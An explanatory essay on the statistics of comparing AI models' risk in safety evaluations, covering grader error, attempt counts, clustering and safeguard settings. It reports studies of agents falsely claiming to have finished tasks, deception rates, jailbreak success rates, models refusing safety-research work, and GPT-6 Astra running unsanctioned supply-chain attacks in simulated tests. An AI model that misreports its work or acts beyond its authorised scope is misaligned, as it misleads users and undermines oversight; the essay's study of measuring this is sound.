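# Reference classes for comparative claims about model risk in safety evaluations

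## Three inferences inside one claim about model risk

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does something harmful or unwanted, and how often. Testers give the model a task, record what it does, and check the record for behaviour that worries them, such as helping to plan an attack or claiming to have finished work it never did. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. A rate of risky behaviour is a propensity result.

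Developers publish such results when they release a model, usually alongside those of an older one. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI called the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the launch page, OpenAI reported results from a new test with difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards of the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goal in 48% of test cases, and Astra in none. A reader who uses figures like these to choose a model, or to make a forecast for one company, makes several statistical inferences, each of which can fail independently.

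### From a run to a rate

A run is one trial of a model on one test scenario. The test conditions are everything apart from the model that can affect the result, including the wording of the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards are on. The same model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in another, so testers usually run each scenario more than once.

A grader, which can be a person, a piece of code or a second language model, then decides whether the run shows the risky behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, code is fast and reproducible but brittle when an answer takes an unexpected form; a language model can grade free text but needs calibration against people; and people are the gold standard but slow and expensive. The guide also distinguishes what a model writes from what happened. For example, an agent (a model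 that acts through software tools) may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied that gap in 9,876 recorded runs of eight models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Code compared the final state of each simulated system with the state the task required, and found 1,730 failures. Advani then searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases of completion ("all set") and phrases of admission ("unable"). In 616 failures, the agent claimed success and admitted nothing. Human labels matched the search on 91.5% of a sample of 200. Language models did much worse as graders because confident wording misled them. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 at telling false successes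 from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The rate is the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs, and it means little unless the reader knows which runs are included in the total. Advani's 616 cases are 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs.

The definition of the behaviour matters as much. Advani counted only explicit claims of success, while *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also counted failures to mention incomplete work. Its agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or never mentioned the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may also finish the job and still misdescribe what it observed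 or produced, which a count of failed tasks would miss.

### An invented claim

Suppose a company wants to put an AI model on its helpdesk, where the model will process refunds and change orders. Someone reads the test results for two candidates and writes:

> Model A misreports failed tasks in 4% of test runs and model B in 2%. Models like A are therefore twice as risky, and our helpdesk running A will misreport one failed task in 25.

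For simplicity, every scenario in this example's test contains a task that the model cannot complete. Every run therefore fails, and "misreports" means that the model tells the customer it succeeded. Advani describes a case from the airline tasks in which the agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database.

The figures are invented but plausible. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, OpenAI describes using a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to check conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and about 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still has a section called "Blocker Deception".

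The passage combines three inferences. The first goes from two samples of runs to a difference between two models, the second from one model to a whole class of models, and the third from a set of test scenarios to one particular helpdesk. Good evidence for one inference does not support the others, so a sound report would state them separately.

### From two samples to a difference between two models

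The 4% and the 2% describe runs that took place, but the writer wants to know how often each model would misreport over all the runs testers might have done in the same way. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, describes an evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. A different handful of runs would have produced different figures.

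A confidence interval expresses that noise as a range around the measured rate. If testers repeated the test many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In one comparison for the GPT-5 card, outside experts tried to get help planning violent attacks from gpt-5-thinking and o3, without knowing which was which, and rated which responses were safer. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking won 65.1% of the time, with an interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. More comparisons would narrow that range but would not correct for a biased judge. If a grader overlooks half of all misreports, the measured rate will be far too low, and the interval around it can still be narrow.

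The usual formula for the interval also assumes independence, meaning that once the overall rate is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of another. Unlike coin tosses, test runs often violate this assumption. If one refund scenario happens to be confusing, twenty runs on it will tend to fail together, so they provide less information about refunds in general than runs on twenty different scenarios would. Anthropic mentions less obvious links between runs, such as a memory shortage on the test machine that makes several fail at once, or files left over from earlier trials. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the history of previous attempts.

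*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) computed standard errors (the usual measure of how far chance moves an estimate) on two popular evaluations, first treating all questions as independent and then accounting for related questions. The standard error could be more than three times as large when related questions were accounted for. An interval three times as wide can easily exceed the gap between two models' scores.

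Test conditions can also affect the rates. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5's deception rate in a test of log falsification was 3.4% when the instructions stated the goal weakly and 21% when they stated it strongly. This result covers only one model and one kind of test. But if model A's testers used more forceful instructions than model B's, the wording could account for the whole difference between 4% and 2%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants grading to be the same for every model compared, and prompts and settings to vary only where the test's purpose requires it.

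Model B is the baseline against which the writer compares model A. Developers often use a model's predecessor as the baseline. For instance, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking and noted that the regressions in most categories of disallowed content were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could readily have produced drops of that size. A different baseline would change the multiple even though model A stayed the same.

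The comparison needs enough runs of both models on the same scenarios, under the same conditions and with the same grader, and an uncertainty interval for the difference between them. Even then, it supports the claim that one model "misreports twice as often", not that it is "twice as risky", because risk also depends on how much harm each misreport does and how often people use the model.

### One case, many reference classes

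In the rest of the invented claim, the writer reasons differently, applying a group's rate to one of its members. Statisticians call the group a reference class.

Suppose a passenger boarding a Boeing 787 at the start of 2025 wants to know the chance of a fatal crash. Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type*, a chart based on Boeing's yearly accident statistics, lists the 787 among the types that had never had a fatal hull loss, a crash that destroys the aircraft and kills people. The rate was therefore zero for 787 flights, but tiny and above zero for commercial jet flights as a whole, and the particular airline's flights would have had a different rate again. The passenger's flight belongs to all of these classes and to many more, such as flights on that route or in that weather, and the classes have different rates. Later in 2025 Air India 171, a 787, crashed, and the rate for the type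 was no longer zero. Philosophers call the question of which class to use the reference class problem.

People easily confuse a reference class with a baseline, because both are things they look at alongside the case in hand. When the passenger says that flying is safer than driving, the estimate for the flight comes from the reference class, and driving is the baseline it is compared with. A change in the figure for cars would not change the estimate for the flight.

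In the helpdesk claim, model B is the baseline for A, and A's test runs are the reference class for the helpdesk. Comparing A with a model C instead of B could change "twice" to "half" but would not affect "one failed task in 25". Using different test scenarios could change "one in 25" even without any comparison with B.

### From one model to its class

"Models like A" has no definite meaning until the writer says how they resemble A. A model class is a set of models that share a property, such as having open weights (the developer publishes the model's files so that anyone can run it), coming from the same developer, or being trained by the same method. Model A will belong to several classes, just as the 787 flight did.

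If the writer means open-weight models, the evidence would have to include rates from comparable tests for a fair number of models of each kind, open-weight and closed, and some measure of how much models vary within each class. The invented claim compares only one model from each class. Ten thousand more runs of A would make the estimate of A's rate more precise but provide no information about any other open-weight model.

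Published results don't clearly settle how much the members of a class differ, and the evidence for grouping models by developer is mixed. Among Advani's eight models, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, while the two Anthropic models were close together, at roughly 30–35%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared five models on 97 tasks and found that Anthropic models had both the fewest and the most confirmed false claims of completion, with 17 for Opus and 55 for Sonnet. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different tasks and counting methods, but they show that the similarity found within a class in one test may not appear in another.

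Advani also draws a conclusion about training method. The Qwen model with the 79% figure is a reasoning model, one that writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and in that chain of thought it tended to rationalise success instead of checking for it. This refutes the idea that reasoning reliably prevents false claims, but it doesn't show that reasoning models as a class make more of them.

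### From the test scenarios to one helpdesk

A deployment is one model in use by one operator, with particular users, tools, instructions and safeguards. The helpdesk is a deployment of A. Even if 4% were A's exact rate over the testers' scenarios, the company would still need a reason to think its own failed tasks resemble those scenarios. Evaluators call this external validity. For a customer-facing application, the International Network recommends that prompts, interaction style and task complexity approximate real usage.

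Many safety tests deliberately differ from real usage, because easy cases no longer separate one good model from another. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says it built its test conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses in ordinary conversations as deceptive, but that o3's deception rate was 47% in coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, such as missing network access. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were about 2.1% and 17%. Part of the gap comes from which requests OpenAI counted, since most ordinary requests can be fulfilled and give a model little occasion to hide a failure. An operator who used the coding figure to forecast o3's deception rate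 in everyday chat would have overestimated it by a factor of about ten.

Tests that closely imitate customer service can still give different results. In Advani's data, false claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 48% in retail and 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom could check independently whether a claim was true, and Advani suggests that this may reduce false claims. This is only a hypothesis, because there was a single domain of that kind, with 15 such cases. The company would want to know whether its own customers can see at once that a refund hasn't arrived.

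Better evidence for "one failed task in 25" would come from running A on the helpdesk's past tickets, with the helpdesk's tools and instructions, or, after launch, from checking a sample of failed cases against the database. Developers can do something similar on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes a method that estimates how often a new model will misbehave in use by generating its responses in simulated deployment. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, the estimates were informative about the rates that followed, and better than estimates from deliberately difficult production data. But those rates cover all of a model's production traffic, and one company's helpdesk is a very small and possibly untypical part of it.

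## What a measured rate estimates

In the tests behind the helpdesk claim, model A misreported failed tasks in 4% of runs and model B in 2%. If the testers counted correctly, these figures are accurate for those runs. But a measured rate is not a fixed property of a model, because it also depends on the test conditions, the scenarios and the grader. Changing any of these can change which model has the lower rate.

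### Descriptions, inferences and evaluations

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines this problem in red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave. Red teams often report an attack success rate, which is roughly how often they get the harmful response they wanted, and compare it across models.

The paper starts with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. This is a descriptive claim about the people in the trial, and it is true. A doctor who expects the same of future patients makes an inferential claim, which could be wrong if the trial was small or its patients unusual. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluative claim. It requires both that the inference holds and that three-year survival is a good measure of superiority, which it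 may not be if the treatment has severe side effects or few patients can get it.

The helpdesk writer moves from a description ("misreports failed tasks in 4% of test runs") to an evaluation ("twice as risky") without stating the inference between them, that A generally misreports more often than B.

In the trial, the inference is about the share of all eligible patients who would survive three years on the treatment. Statisticians call a population quantity like this an estimand, and the trial's 65% is an estimate of it. For red teaming, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand as a probability, which in its simplest form is:

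α = Pr[ s(M(x)) = 1 ]

Here x is a random request from a stated population of requests, M(x) is the model's response under stated conditions, and s equals 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The criterion s is the verdict an ideal judge would reach. The grader, which does not appear in the formula, imperfectly approximates that verdict.

They argue that two measured rates support a comparison if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that a difference between the estimands would be evidence for the claim. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own estimand. A biased grader or badly chosen requests can prevent this. Extra runs reduce sampling error but don't fix a failure of either condition.

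### One attempt or many

Red-teaming studies mix up rates based on different numbers of attempts, which is like mixing up two-year and three-year rates in a medical study. Some studies give each prompt a single attempt, while others give it many and count the prompt as a success if any attempt works. Both call the result a success rate, although the second is the share of prompts that worked at least once, not the share of attempts that worked.

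Suppose two models have the single-attempt rates from the helpdesk claim, but for compliance with harmful requests. Model A always complies with 4% of the prompts and never with the others. Model B has a 2% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the prompt. The chance that B complies at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k.

| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
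| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% |
| 15 | 4% | 26% |

A's rate is twice B's with one attempt, but B's is more than six times A's with 15. Both rows are correct, but the first applies to a user who asks once and gives up, and the last to someone with a script that keeps trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with repeated attempts, such as one by the security company Gray Swan with 15 attempts per scenario. Converting between single-attempt and repeated-attempt rates requires knowing how the chance of success varies from prompt to prompt.

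Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two success rates that measured different things. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method for getting a chat model to comply with harmful requests succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for an older method. The 31% came from one response per prompt. For the 89%, a scoring program picked the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, so the result is close to the share of prompts for which at least one response succeeded. A prompt with only a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. The newer method may still be better, but this comparison can't establish that.

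To find out how much the counting rule mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 settings for how the model generates text. The single-response rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 varied a good deal. The share varied because many prompts had practically no chance of success under some settings, while more of them had a small chance under others, with little change in the average. Models A and B in the table are an extreme version of the same pattern.

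Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at a large study by Chu and colleagues, which gave each of 17 methods about 50 attempts per prompt but gave the baseline, the same prompts with no special method, only one. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the baseline's success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, its success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most had stayed below 60%. The graders were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but much of the special methods' apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

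A cap on computing power raises a similar problem for agents. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap changes measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

### Which scenarios count

Validity can fail before any response is graded. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate developers' usage policies. Even with one attempt and no special method, the models' success rates ranged from 31% to 52%, and reached 80% or more in some categories. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless.

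Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and judged that, of the ten about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. One request in the adult content category was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?", which is acceptable under any sensible reading of a usage policy. A test like this penalises a model for answering harmless questions, so it partly ranks models by how readily they refuse.

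Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related weakness. A model's rate may be higher for adult content than for crime only because the adult content prompts were easier to comply with. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison when both sets of prompts come from real conversations with a deployed system. Each rate then estimates how often the model complies with the harmful requests of that kind that its users send.

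When a model can decline tasks, the total also needs a definition that settles whether declined tasks count. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, often refused the work. Suppose one model refuses 80 of 100 tasks and sabotages 2 of the other 20, while a second accepts all 100 and sabotages 4. The first model has a lower rate per task offered (2% against 4%) but a higher rate per task accepted (10% against 4%).

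Giving both models identical scenarios often makes the comparison fair, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair comparison. If a developer's training data for a new version include the test prompts, the test stops being a valid measure of that version, even though the test itself is unchanged. Conversely, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but it can apply the same definition of toxic speech to both.

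### When the grader makes mistakes

Even if the scenarios and the number of attempts are sound, the grader can miss real misreports and flag honest reports. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real misreports that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest reports that it flags.

Let r be the true rate, the share of runs that contain a misreport. The grader flags a share TPR of those runs, which contributes TPR × r to the measured rate. The remaining share of runs, 1 − r, contain honest reports, and the grader flags FPR × (1 − r) of the total by mistake. Adding the two gives the formula in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper:

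measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Now suppose both helpdesk candidates misreport in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of each candidate's misreports. The grader also wrongly flags 1% of B's honest reports but 3% of A's, perhaps because A writes longer and vaguer messages.

- Model B: 0.9 × 1% + 1% × 99% = 1.9%
- Model A: 0.9 × 1% + 3% × 99% = 3.9%

Model A appears to misreport twice as often as Model B, but the entire difference comes from the grader. The measured rates round to the 4% and 2% in the helpdesk claim.

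False alarms matter so much here because the behaviour is rare. With 99 honest runs for every misreport, even a small false positive rate produces more false flags than true ones, and about three-quarters of the flags on A are false. Yet the grader would look excellent in a validation report, because it correctly classifies 98.9% of B's runs and 96.9% of A's.

Equal accuracy would not solve the problem either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. Its mistakes are mostly misses for one model and mostly false alarms for the other, so the measured rates average 46% and 60%, respectively.

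Real graders can make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a red-teaming study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose graders often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based grader put an attack's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model grading the same attack put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. At least one of those graders must have been badly wrong about Haiku, and a reader who saw only one set of results would not know that the order of the models depended on the grader.

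Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Testers should say exactly what they are measuring, including the population of attacks and the criterion for success.
- They should choose estimands whose difference would support the claim they want to make.
- They should check that complying with each test prompt really would be harmful.
- They should report the grader's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack method, and correct the rates if the errors differ.

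Studies rarely do the last of these, according to the authors, although the basic correction is simple algebra. Rearranging the formula gives:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A, that is (3.87% − 3%) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 1%. The inputs are hard to measure accurately. If a hand check had put A's false positive rate at 2% instead of 3%, the corrected rate would have been 2.1%, more than double the true rate. To correct a rate this low, testers need people to check many honest runs from each model.

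### Safeguards on or off

A deployed model usually runs alongside other programs. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's protection against cyber abuse as layers: refusals learned in training, classifiers that look for dangerous activity, and detection of abuse after the fact. Testers have to decide which layers to leave on, and the rate they measure is for the system with those layers.

In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026), AISI asked models to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and recorded whether they attacked targets outside it. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, one layer of its safeguards, to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

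Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

The 29.2% estimates how often Astra, without its classifiers, completes such an attack in scenarios like AISI's. It does not estimate the rate for the public product, whose standard safeguards should block the behaviour, as AISI notes. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a later capability test, warns that results with safeguards disabled "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged".

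Testing with the classifier off is useful because a classifier that blocks nearly everything hides most of the model's behaviour, and an operator would want to know what happens when the classifier fails. OpenAI also runs most of the safety tests in its Astra card without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI switched the classifiers off and gave the models access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it.

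Someone comparing two products, however, needs the rates with the safeguards on, and these can rank the models differently. If the safeguards on both models stopped 90% of the attacks in AISI's scenarios, Astra's rate would fall from 29.2% to 2.9% and Sol's from 6.3% to 0.6%, so Astra's would still be more than four times Sol's. But if Astra's safeguards stopped 95% and Sol's only 50%, Astra's rate would be 1.5% and Sol's 3.2%. The safeguard percentages are invented, but there is little reason to expect equal protection, because OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026.

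AISI's result also depended on the instructions. When the institute rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra completed attacks on simulated internet targets only occasionally. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply, identical for every model, to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. Help Net Security reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If a person had been there to say no, Astra's rate might have been lower, while the rates for the other two would presumably have stayed the same.

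### When the order survives a flawed test

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that a flaw that affects every model in the same way should not change how the models rank. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows which of two people is heavier. In the Astra card, OpenAI again warns against reading its error rates as production rates, but it shows the scores of earlier models "to shed light on relative performance".

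The formula implies that if a grader has the same TPR and FPR for both models, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, the model with the higher true rate will also have the higher measured rate on average. But the ratio between the measured rates will usually differ from the ratio between the true rates. For example, with true rates of 1% and 2%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, the measured rates are 3.9% and 4.7%, so a model that misbehaves twice as often has a measured rate only about 20% higher.

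If one model has the lower rate in every kind of scenario, it will also have the lower overall rate on any mix of scenarios, even an unrepresentative one, provided both models get the same mix. If each model does better in some kinds, the order depends on the mix, and this seems to be true of Astra and Sol. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. AISI found the opposite order, and both organisations had cyber safeguards off.

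The two results are compatible because they concern different behaviour in different scenarios, but they make it hard to interpret general claims about the models, such as OpenAI's claim that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions "overall". A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, criticises the launch announcement for leaving out independent findings that weaken this claim.

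An overall violation rate is defined only for a particular mix of scenarios. If the two tests were combined and both kinds of violation counted as equally bad, Astra would have the lower rate when AISI's scenarios made up less than about 71% of the mix, and Sol would have the lower rate when they made up more. That threshold is unsuitable for decisions because the violations are not equally bad and real use is not a mix of the two tests. OpenAI has broader evidence for its claim, including a simulation of its own staff's coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That result is for a definite mix of tasks, but one that reflects work inside OpenAI.

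Changes to the instructions can also alter a comparison. In another set of tests in the Astra card, models worked in simulated office software, with and without a policy telling them when to stop and ask the user for approval. Without the policy, Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8% and Astra's was 3.4%. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so Sol's rate went from more than five times Astra's to less than three times. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from slightly worse than Sol (19.7%) to slightly better (7.2%), though differences of about one percentage point may be due to chance. OpenAI turns the policy on by default, so the rates with the policy are more relevant to users.

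The reply is weakest when testers build a test from the failures of one of the models they are comparing. If an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with only 10 in common, they are equally safe on the full set. But a developer who keeps only the 100 prompts the old model failed will measure a failure rate of 100% for the old model and 10% for the new one.

OpenAI's practice is a less extreme version of this. As with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it drew its hardest conversations from areas where its existing models were weak, and for one set of harmful requests it told attacker models to find prompts that worked on past GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and Sol are therefore "expected". Half of the prompts in that set came from an attacker that wasn't used to produce Astra's training data, which guards against Astra having simply learned the test.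 To also remove the selection against the older models, OpenAI would need prompts chosen without regard to which model fails on them, or an equal number built to defeat Astra.

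## Comparing the rates of two models

Suppose the helpdesk testers ran both models on the same kinds of scenario, under the same conditions, with a grader that made no mistakes. Model A misreported in 20 of 500 runs (4%) and model B in 10 of 500 (2%), but chance could still explain the difference.

### An interval for the difference

Much of the recent work on this problem starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which applied standard formulas from other experimental sciences to tests of language models. The standard error of a rate p measured over n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 0.88 percentage points for A and 0.63 for B. To get the standard error of the difference, the analyst squares both figures, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 1.08 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

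2 ± 1.96 × 1.08, or about −0.1 to 4.1 points

The interval includes zero, so by the usual standard the test has established neither that A misreports more often than B nor that their rates are equal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every possible rate as equally likely, then updates on the counts. For the helpdesk figures, it gives a probability of about 96% that A's true rate is higher. A company choosing between two otherwise equal products could reasonably pick B on that evidence, but a public claim that A is worse needs stronger evidence.

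The test was also rather small for its purpose. If the true rates were exactly 4% and 2%, 500 runs of each model would produce an interval that excludes zero only about 46% of the time. Raising that chance to 80%, a common target, would take about 1,140 runs of each.

With far fewer runs, the formula becomes unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. If a model has no misreports in 20 runs, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, although a model with a true rate of 10% would also have no misreports about one time in eight. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the older Wilson interval. The corresponding method for a difference gives −0.2 to 4.3 points for the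 helpdesk models, so the choice of formula hardly matters with 500 runs.

### Repeated runs on the same scenarios

The calculation assumed 500 independent runs of each model. Suppose instead that the testers wrote 50 scenarios and ran each model ten times on every one. Runs on the same scenario tend to come out alike. Statisticians measure how alike with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs on one scenario resemble each other no more than runs on different scenarios do, and 1 if they always agree. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of a rate (the square of its standard error). With m runs per scenario, it is:

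design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Each model's 500 runs therefore give about as much information as 135 independent runs, and the interval widens by a factor of √3.7 (about 1.9), to between −2.1 and 6.1 points. The probability that A is worse falls from 96% to roughly 83%.

This wider interval applies to scenarios of the same kind in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model's different answers to one question. If only those 50 scenarios matter, there is no data noise, and the interval is about 0.2 to 3.8 points. So the same thousand runs can show that A misreports more often on these 50 scenarios without showing it for refunds and order changes in general, which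 is the claim the helpdesk writer needs.

The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and real values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths problems generated from templates, each of which yields many variants. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, while among coding tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was about 0.03.

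Both of Qiu's examples test ability. For safety tests, developers seldom publish what a reader would need to estimate the correlation. Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found none that reported it. The paper, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is a single-author preprint from the research group of the security vendor APIsec. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one harmful response. For one of those four, about half of the sampled responses were harmful. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt, 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

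Testers who have the full data can calculate clustered standard errors, which estimate from the results themselves how closely runs on one scenario agree. This method needs a fair number of scenarios. Qiu tried a similar correction that resamples whole templates, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. For 40 coding tasks from a single project, the intervals never contained the true score, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. Widening the ordinary interval with a correlation estimated from earlier results worked much better, and a developer that tests each new model on the same suite already has such results.

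### Events are not runs

A single run can contain several unwanted events, and treating each as if it came from a separate run exaggerates the evidence. For example, in the tests described in AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, AISI ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge for a total of 122 runs. It catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in ten of the runs. The report gives the number of runs for two of the models, and the remaining figures below are calculated by subtraction.

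| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, but only 8.2% of runs contained an unsanctioned action. Neither figure is specific to one model. The share of runs with an unsanctioned action was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol.

The runs were not independent. If they had been, two equally risky models would show a gap that large by chance only about 2% of the time. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Later agents also found and reused material that an earlier agent had left. The nine affected runs of Mythos 5 may therefore amount to only a few independent occurrences, and no standard formula can calculate how many from the totals. Test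 conditions also varied because the instructions were misconfigured in some runs. The report is good evidence that the behaviour can happen, but AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

### The same scenarios for both models

The intervals for the helpdesk models are calculated as if the two models' results were unrelated, which they would be if each model had its own scenarios. When both models get the same scenarios, a paired comparison can be much more precise, because a confusing refund request that both models mishandle doesn't help the testers determine which is better.

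In the earlier example, each model was run once on each of 500 different scenarios. If eight of B's ten misreports occurred on scenarios where A also misreported, then A failed alone on 12 scenarios and B alone on two. The interval for the difference is then about 0.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero. If the two models had never failed on the same scenario, the interval would have been −0.1 to 4.1, as before. The rates are 4% and 2% in both cases, so the rates alone don't show whether the interval excludes zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* asks developers to publish the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

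Pairing also recovers some of the precision lost to clustering. In the version with 50 scenarios and ten runs on each, if the two models' underlying rates were correlated at 0.8 across scenarios, the interval would narrow from [−2.1, 6.1] to [−0.5, 4.5].

On ability tests, the gains are often large. In Wang's example, HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models would need to differ by 11 points to pass the usual threshold in an unpaired comparison, by 8 in a paired one, and by 2 to 4 if the testers also averaged many answers to each problem. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise, which repeated runs reduce, usually exceeded data noise once the comparison was paired. Qiu found that extra problems from the same template add little, but this is consistent with Wang's results because Qiu measured the score of one model. That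 score varies with the difficulty of the templates, and much of this variation cancels out in a paired comparison.

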